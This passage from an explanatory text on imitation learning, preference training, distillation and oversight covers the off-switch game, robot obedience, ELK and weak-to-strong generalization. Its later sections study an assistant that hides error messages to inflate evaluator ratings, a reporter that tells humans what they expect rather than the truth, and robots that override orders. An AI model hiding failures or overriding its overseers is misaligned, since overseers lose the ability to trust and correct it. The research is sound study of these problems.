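where x is the prompt and y the answer. The second term penalizes answers that have become much likelier than they were under the SFT model. Without it, the policy could drift toward odd text that the reward model overrates.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model 73 percent of the time, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

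Like IRL, this method treats human choices as noisy evidence of a reward and then trains a policy on that reward. But here the human compares answers written by the model instead of writing her own. She can recognize a better answer than she could write, so the policy isn't limited to her skill. Each comparison also shows which answer she rejected, whereas with a demonstration, the learner has to infer what else the expert could have done and how much worse it would have been. And because the model wrote the answers, her judgments cover mistakes it actually makes, as an expert's corrections do in DAgger.

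Judging answers also has weaknesses. If all nine answers contain the same error, ranking them won't reveal the right answer, but a written demonstration would. A labeler who can't check a claim may also prefer whichever answer sounds right.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains, but most of it is harmless. Labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the reward for every answer to one prompt wouldn't change their comparisons. It wouldn't affect the model's behavior either, because the model doesn't choose its prompts.

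### Inferring a reward from written answers

IRL in the original sense can also be applied to language models, using only the written answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted an existing method, IQLearn, whose loss for each token a in the human text is

−log π(a|s) + λ [log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]².

The first term is ordinary SFT, and it is the only term left when λ is 0. The expression in brackets is the reward that would make the model's current policy optimal. Cao and colleagues derived the same formula, except that here the next state s′ is certain, because adding a token has only one result. Squaring the reward penalizes large values, much as Ng and Russell's method did. The state values v come from the model's own outputs, so the method needs no second network.

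The added term ties each token to the value of the text that follows, while SFT treats every token as a separate prediction. In tests on math problems, summaries and translation, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, adding the term gave small gains in quality and clearly more varied answers. Variety could help a later preference stage, which needs different answers to compare, but Wulfmeier and colleagues didn't test that. On the largest model, a training step took about 1.4 seconds instead of 1.0. They also adapted GAIL, but it worked only when starting from a model already trained with SFT, and it was very hard to keep stable on a newer model.

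When training included some of the model's own answers, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.64 with a standard quality score for summaries and 0.43 for translations. The equivalent rewards from plain SFT had correlations near zero. For math problems the correlation was only 0.17, probably because the score depends only on the final number in the answer.

### Why a reward can help without adding information

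Learning a reward model from human comparisons and then training the policy against it usually works better than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly to favor the preferred answers. This is surprising because the reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond those comparisons, and the answers that the policy later generates add none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain the difference in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

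They first proved that under ideal conditions there should be no difference. The core of the argument is short:

1. Let an answer's reward be the log of the probability that some policy gives it. Each policy then defines one reward.
2. Fitting this reward to the comparisons picks out the policy π̂ that explains them best. A direct method does the same thing and stops there.
3. The two-stage method goes on to maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. As in the taxi model, the solution gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The exponential of a log probability is the probability itself, so the result is π̂ again.

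The argument assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, which is roughly true because both usually start as copies of the same network.

The experimental results did not match the theorem. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize posts, giving both methods the same comparisons, starting point and optimizer. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as the amount of data changed. Nearly tripling the number of posts the policy summarized in training barely helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from more training.

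Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. In a maze, a learner can learn what counts as success just by seeing that good paths reach the exit without crossing walls, but to learn the policy directly it needs to know the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so the reward model is more accurate. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Ng and Russell's early case for IRL also relied on the reward being simpler than the policy.

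If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used summaries only two words long, and the two-stage method gained at most about 1 point. Second, they scored full-length summaries by word overlap with a particular human-written summary, and the two-stage method gained nothing. A perfect judge in the second test would have to know the human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The second test is more convincing because two-word summaries differ from long ones in many other ways, such as leaving almost no room for errors to build up.

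### A teacher for every token

A language model continues from its own text when it answers a question, so it can drift away from its training data like any other clone. On-policy distillation addresses this by the same principle as DAgger. A model called the student writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, scores each token:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

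If the student wrote a token it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives that token only 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave the token 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +0.4. When the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero. The teacher can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in one pass over the finished answer, without writing anything itself. GAIL needed a classifier to estimate how expert-like an action was, but here the expert is a program, and anyone running it can look up its probabilities.

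Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives an example in which a student model is asked how many ice cubes remain after someone puts them in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model's scores were lowest for the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole response a single low score, without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

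The first two rows of training in the table below use a grade for each answer or copied text, and the last adds a teacher's scores. Alibaba's Qwen team reported these results for a small model in 2025, on competition math and on hard science questions:

| Training | Math | Science | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 GPU hours |
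| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 GPU hours |

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with a similar model that had already been trained to copy 400,000 model-written answers and scored 60 percent on the math test. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts. By extending a trend line, the lab estimated that further copying would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score. In another experiment, a model trained on 5,120 attempts at a single math problem nearly matched the teacher on the whole test.

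Copying falls further behind than Foster and colleagues' theorem might suggest, but the theorem's conditions don't hold when a small student can't represent a large teacher's policy, or when the teacher picks its tokens partly at random and so is not a consistent expert. Distillation also takes little compute partly because somebody has already trained the teacher. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled it into a copy of the original model, the copy caught up in a seventh to a tenth of the steps because it didn't have to discover the strategy.

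Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that even a capable teacher can also mislead the student after the student has made an error, because the teacher is then continuing text it would never have written. A low score shows that a token was bad but not what should replace it, so a student that almost never produces the right token gets little direct help. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the method works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student's training hasn't already covered. A blog post also called *On Policy Distillation* (2026) reports research that found the token-by-token score brittle on long tasks.

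A language model also has fewer ways to recover from a mistake than a racing kart, because it can't erase a token. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is why training on the model's own text improved their results so little. A model that reasons at length can still write that it made a mistake and try again.

Distillation can also restore skills that a model loses when it learns new facts. Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant on company documents, mixed with ordinary chat to preserve its existing behavior. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 percent, but its instruction-following score fell from 85 to 79 percent. The lab then distilled the original assistant into the new one using unrelated prompts, which raised the instruction-following score to 83 percent and the company-knowledge score to 41 percent.

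### A model that serves as its own teacher

Often no stronger model is available to act as a teacher, only an expert's demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and the expert's answer, with instructions to respond in its own words. The student receives only the question and generates an answer, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's.

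They also describe this as a form of IRL. Suppose a model with policy π_k learns from a reward r and pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from π_k. Its best new policy π\* gives each answer a probability proportional to π_k · exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r = β(log π\* − log π_k) + constant.

Normally nobody knows π\*. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model behaves like π\* once it has seen the demonstration c, so up to scale the reward is

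r = log π(y|x,c) − log π_k(y|x).

An answer earns a high reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model more likely to give it. This assumption plays the same role as Boltzmann-rationality in other IRL methods, but it concerns how well the model understands an example rather than how well a person makes choices.

In a test where the model had to choose the right software tool for a request, it succeeded 42 percent of the time without a demonstration and 100 percent with one. Each demonstration was a correct answer to the same request, so this result is weaker evidence than the training results. On the questions about natural disasters, the self-taught model gave fully correct answers 89 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, it scored 98 percent, compared with 80 percent for SFT.

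The difference was larger when the demonstrations left out the reasoning. A model that normally reasons at length scored 31.2 percent on medical questions. SFT on short answers made it reason less, and its score fell to 23.5 percent. When the model taught itself from the same answers, it kept most of its reasoning and scored 43.7 percent. Self-teaching takes about four times as long as SFT and depends on the model's ability to learn from an example. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion.

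The teacher has information the student lacks, so an imitation gap can reappear. Students sometimes began their answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens in training, which they admit is a makeshift solution. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that shows the teacher the correct answer to a math problem. How much the teacher should see is an open question. The prompts in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) range from a full solution, through a strategy hint and a general direction, to just the type of problem.

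### Who writes the demonstrations now

Even in 2022, only about a sixth of the prompts in InstructGPT's three datasets had human-written answers. No public figure seems to exist for the share at the leading laboratories in late 2026. However, Fu, Huang and colleagues conclude from reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Thinking Machines Lab's work that developers are moving toward training on text the model itself has written, alongside reinforcement learning and copying from stronger models.

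Developers still train language models to imitate experts, but some of the experts are now other models. OpenAI's labelers wrote about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT, while the small math model at Thinking Machines Lab was first trained on 400,000 written by another model. A student model can pick up its teacher's habits as well as its skills. LMSYS (2026) reported training a student to reason more briefly without losing performance, using only a teacher's token scores and no reward for correct answers.

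## The off-switch game: who should decide when the learner knows more

People who write answers for a language model often know things the model doesn't. But a machine can know more than the person it is helping, and then it is less clear who should have the final say. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the simpler case, in which the human knows more.

### When the human knows what an act is worth

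The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. A robot can carry out an act, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If the robot carries out the act, both players receive U, the act's value to the human. Otherwise, both receive 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

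Suppose a household robot could throw out a box of old papers. With probability 0.6 this is worth 10 points to the owner, who needs the space. With probability 0.4 it loses her 10 points, because she wants to keep the papers. The robot's options are worth:

- throwing the box out: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- asking first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she says yes only if she wants the papers gone

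Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, asking is never worse than the better of the other two options. By never acting, the robot would miss the good outcomes, and by always acting, it would suffer the bad ones. The advantage of asking is the smaller of these two losses:

min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }.

Here the losses are 6 and 4, so asking is 4 points better than going ahead. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot were 99 percent sure that she wanted the papers gone, going ahead would be worth 9.8 and asking 9.9.

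Asking helps only because her answer depends on U. If a faulty fuse switched the robot off 40 percent of the time regardless of U, waiting to see whether the fuse held would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 expected from acting immediately.

A person who sometimes decides wrongly falls between the rational owner and the fuse. If she is right with probability p, asking is worth

0.6 × 10p − 0.4 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 4,

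which is more than 2 only if p is above 0.6. If the robot were 95 percent sure, p would have to be above 0.95. In this example, then, the robot should ask only if she is more likely to be right than its own best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off between confidence in the machine's decision and confidence in the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

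Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what its owner wants can't tell which act to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. Excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more acts to choose from.

### When only the machine knows

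Now suppose the robot has read the papers and can tell whether the owner would want them, while she has forgotten what is in the box. She goes by the odds and agrees to throw the box out, since that is worth 2 points on average. A robot that always asks her therefore earns 2, while one that decides for itself earns 6 if it has the right objective.

She could keep the off switch and still earn 6 if the robot proposed throwing the box out only when she would want that, and if she approved every proposal. But she would have no information of her own for deciding when to refuse, so the switch would give her little protection.

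The proviso about the objective matters a great deal. Let q be the probability that the robot has the right objective, and suppose that a robot with the wrong one does the exact opposite of what she would want. Letting the robot decide is then worth

6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4

on average, which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6.

The owner can't determine q just by watching the robot. She sees which boxes it throws out, but not what was in them, and a robot that keeps the papers she would want may throw out the same number as one that keeps the heaviest boxes. The roles in the IRL problem are reversed, since she must now infer the robot's objective without knowing the facts behind its behavior. Opening some boxes could show her that the robot isn't just keeping the heaviest ones. It wouldn't rule out an objective that gives the right result on every box she can judge and the wrong one on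 papers in a language she can't read.

Machines that know better than experts already exist. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. A person who has to approve that model's next experiment may know less than the model about whether it is worth running, much like the owner who has forgotten what is in the box.

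Models don't beat experts at every kind of research judgment. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. But the benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model that judged proposals better than they did would also lose points.

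### What obedience costs and protects

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human gives an order at every step, and the robot may disobey it. Both see the same facts, but only the human knows the objective, which is a weighted sum of features. Her orders are Boltzmann-rational, so she sometimes gives a wrong one. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far.

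Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying. They proved that this advantage is never negative if the robot's model is correct and it plans for its average estimate of the weights. Always obeying is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the robot learns to tell her good orders from her mistakes, and in the long run it follows only the good ones. The more mistakes she makes, the more she can eventually gain from the robot's autonomy, but the longer the robot takes to learn what she wants.

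Obedience protects the owner when the robot's model of her objective is wrong. Suppose a self-driving car can go slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its model of the owner's objective has a single feature, speed. If the weight on speed is positive, fast is best, and if it is negative, slow is best. No weight makes medium the best choice. Suppose the owner orders medium speed because she wants to arrive soon without getting carsick. A car that acts on this model will never follow the order, because under the model the order can only be a mistake.

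In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the human's features disobeyed too often and could do worse than fully obedient robots. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than fully obedient ones. By contrast, irrelevant features caused serious trouble for apprenticeship learning on the simulated highway.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The method is for a robot that acts on the weights under which the person's orders are most probable. If such a robot has seen only one order, it should almost always obey it, because some set of weights usually makes that order the best choice. So the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed on the evidence of that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, its list is probably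 missing features, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The check is harder to interpret when the robot also knows more than the human. If an order makes no sense to the robot, the human may care about something its model leaves out, or she may not know something the robot knows. The robot should obey in the first case and tell her what it knows in the second.

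### When each side has part of the facts

In practice, the human and the machine usually each know something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to cover this. Both players still share a payoff, but each sees only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues proved that:

- If the human knows everything the machine has observed, the machine can always defer to her without losing anything. She doesn't have to know the whole truth, only as much as the machine.
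- If the machine knows everything she has observed, it never needs to defer.
- If the machine can tell her everything it has observed before the decision, it can again always defer.

When the human and the machine each have information they can't fully share, a machine that always defers to the human can lower the payoff, even though the human is rational and both want the same outcome. The human can learn something about the facts from the machine's request only if the machine asks in some situations and not in others.

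Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less often, contrary to what one might expect. Better information never lowers the payoff that the best pair of policies can achieve, but it can make deference more or less frequent. If the human ignores what the machine's request reveals, giving her more information can lower the payoff.

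Assistance games in general have a related problem. Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Emmons and colleagues that when the human sees only part of the situation, even a machine that shares her objective can have an incentive to interfere with what she observes.

The proofs assume a single decision, a rational human and questions that don't reduce the payoff. The last assumption matters because a robot that is 99 percent sure about the box gains only 0.1 points by asking, so it shouldn't ask if a question takes even 1 point's worth of the owner's time. The proofs also assume that the machine has the right objective, which the owner can't check. Garber and colleagues add that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, so even the policy with the highest payoff may not be the one she would want.

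Still, the result about communication suggests a solution. If the robot describes the papers to the owner, she knows what it knows, and asking her is worth 6 points again. This works only if she has time to listen and understands the description, and if the description is true.

### Learning from someone who sees less

A robot that knows more than its owner can also learn the wrong thing from her. Suppose she has many boxes like the first one and, going by the odds, throws them all out unopened. The robot can see what is inside. A clone copies her perfectly, because it can see everything she responds to. There is no imitation gap, but the clone ignores the contents and throws out every box too, so it earns 2 points per box instead of the 6 it could earn by using what it sees.

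An IRL program may do no better. Let g be the value to her of throwing out papers she doesn't want, and b the value of throwing out papers she does want. The program sees her throw out both kinds. If it assumes that she knows what is in the boxes and acts optimally, it concludes that g and b are both at least 0, so it throws everything out too. If it correctly assumes that she knows only the odds, it can conclude only that

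0.6g + 0.4b ≥ 0,

which doesn't reveal whether b is negative.

The robot could learn more from boxes with different odds. If she throws a box out whenever the chance that she doesn't want the papers is above 50 percent, and keeps it otherwise, then b must equal −g. The robot can then look inside each box and decide correctly, which earns 6 points per box of the original kind. So a learner can do better than an expert who knows less, but it needs a correct model of what the expert believed when she acted.

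### When feedback depends on what the human sees

Judging results is often easier than demonstrating a task, but a person can judge only what she sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a machine learns from such judgments in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their model extends the usual Boltzmann-rational model for comparisons.

Let G(s) be the total reward of a complete run s, and let o be the part of the run that the human sees. She doesn't know s, but she has beliefs about it: B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. Her estimate of the run's value is the average over these beliefs,

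V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

and she compares runs by these estimates instead of their true totals. Standard training methods assume that she sees the whole run, so they treat her estimate V(o) as the true value G(s). The machine then learns to produce runs that look good to her.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs software, and the human evaluator sees only a log of its work. The assistant has already installed one package, which is worth 1 point. Installing a second adds 10 points, and a failed attempt deducts 5. The assistant can also turn off error messages before trying. A success then looks the same as usual, but a failure leaves no trace in the log and deducts 6 points instead of 5, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

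When the log doesn't mention the second package, the assistant may have skipped it or may have hidden a failure. If she thinks both are equally likely, she values such a log at −2, because skipping gives a total of 1 and a hidden failure gives −5. An open failure has a total of −4, so it looks worse to her than a log that doesn't mention the package. The table shows the expected totals in this case and in another where the installation rarely works and she is much more suspicious.

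| What the assistant does | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true value | Value as she judges it | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true value | Value as she judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the second package | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success and failure are equally likely, the assistant should try without hiding errors, but her judgments reward hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant does well by making her overestimate its work. When success is unlikely, the assistant should skip the package. But she would probably take its silence for a hidden failure, so it makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. They call this overjustification. They proved that, if each state always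 produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to her but isn't must show at least one of these problems, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her.

She is mistaken about the assistant, not the software. If she knew exactly how often this assistant hid failures and reasoned perfectly, her average estimate would be correct, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors.

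A designer who knows the human's beliefs can build them into the learning method, but the objective may still be ambiguous. The human's comparisons are enough to find the best policy when she sees everything, but when she sees only part of each run, they reveal only average totals over the runs she thinks possible. In the software example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant turned error messages off. If she thinks both are equally likely, her judgments fit the true totals of 11 points each and totals of 1 point for an open success and 21 for one with errors turned off equally well. A machine that learned the second pair would turn error messages off even though its model of her beliefs was correct.

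Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated human whose beliefs they knew. It led to the best policy in three of the four cases where standard training had failed. In the fourth, on the left of the table, the assistant still hid errors. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the human's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the rewards. For complex tasks, though, nobody has a full description of what evaluators believe. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them.

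### Asking the machine what it knows

The evaluator wouldn't have to guess whether the installation failed if she could ask the assistant and rely on its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about the problem of training a machine to give such answers.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. For each possible plan, the system predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People rate the predicted pictures, and the system carries out the plan whose picture they rate highest. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of them lead to a picture of a diamond when the real diamond is gone. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow represent what really happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a reporter, an additional part that uses the system's internal representation to answer questions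 such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the training data has to come from easy cases. At least two kinds of reporter fit this data:

- A direct translator converts the system's internal account of events into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that answer.

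The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training question, because in easy cases people believe the truth. If the diamond is gone but the picture still shows it, the direct translator says it is gone and the human simulator says it is still there.

More easy questions can't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, just as more recordings from one environment couldn't show whether the expert in the two rooms liked the button or the room it led to. Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people answer 1 in 100 questions wrongly, a perfect human simulator still matches all 100 answers, because it is in effect a clone of the person who wrote them, while the direct translator matches only 99.

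One reason for optimism is that the system has already worked out what is happening, so putting that into words might be the easiest way to answer. But Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure which reporter training would produce, and they wanted a method that works even in the worst case. More cameras would help, but a complicated enough plan might still mislead people. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

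### A weaker teacher and a stronger student

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned part of this question into an imitation experiment. They wanted to know whether a capable model that learns from a less capable teacher copies the teacher's mistakes or learns the task itself. In place of a human, they used a small language model as the teacher:

1. The small model trains on correct answers to part of a task.
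2. It then labels new examples, and gets some of them wrong.
3. A much larger pretrained model, the student, trains on these labels.
4. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 60 percent of the gap.

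With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level model as the teacher, ordinary training typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confident answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher, raised this to nearly 80 percent. For reward models, the student recovered only about 10 percent.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons the experiment may be easier than the real problem. The student had already been trained on a lot of text by people far more capable than its teacher, so it may have been able to do the tasks before it learned from the teacher. Future systems may also be able to predict human mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 could predict a small model's. A student that can predict its teacher's mistakes can also learn to reproduce them, which would make it a human simulator.

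A later theorem makes this concern precise for squared errors. Suppose the student chooses the function closest to the teacher's labels from a set that contains the truth, and that every average of two functions in the set also belongs to it. Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher,

where all three are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student differs from the teacher by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student flexible enough to match every one of the teacher's labels has no disagreement and gains nothing. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends this relationship to other measures of error.

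Other researchers have tried to improve the teacher. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gave the weak teacher arguments from a debate between strong models as extra context, and students trained on the teacher's labels did better.

Two theoretical papers look for the explanation in what the student learned before the teacher trained it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) focuses on pretraining, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the process as drawing out features from knowledge the student already has. If this is right, a weak teacher can do well when it only has to indicate which of the student's skills to use. It would have more trouble teaching what a particular group of people wants if the student hasn't already learned that in pretraining. The poor results for reward models fit this explanation,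 although Burns and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish it.
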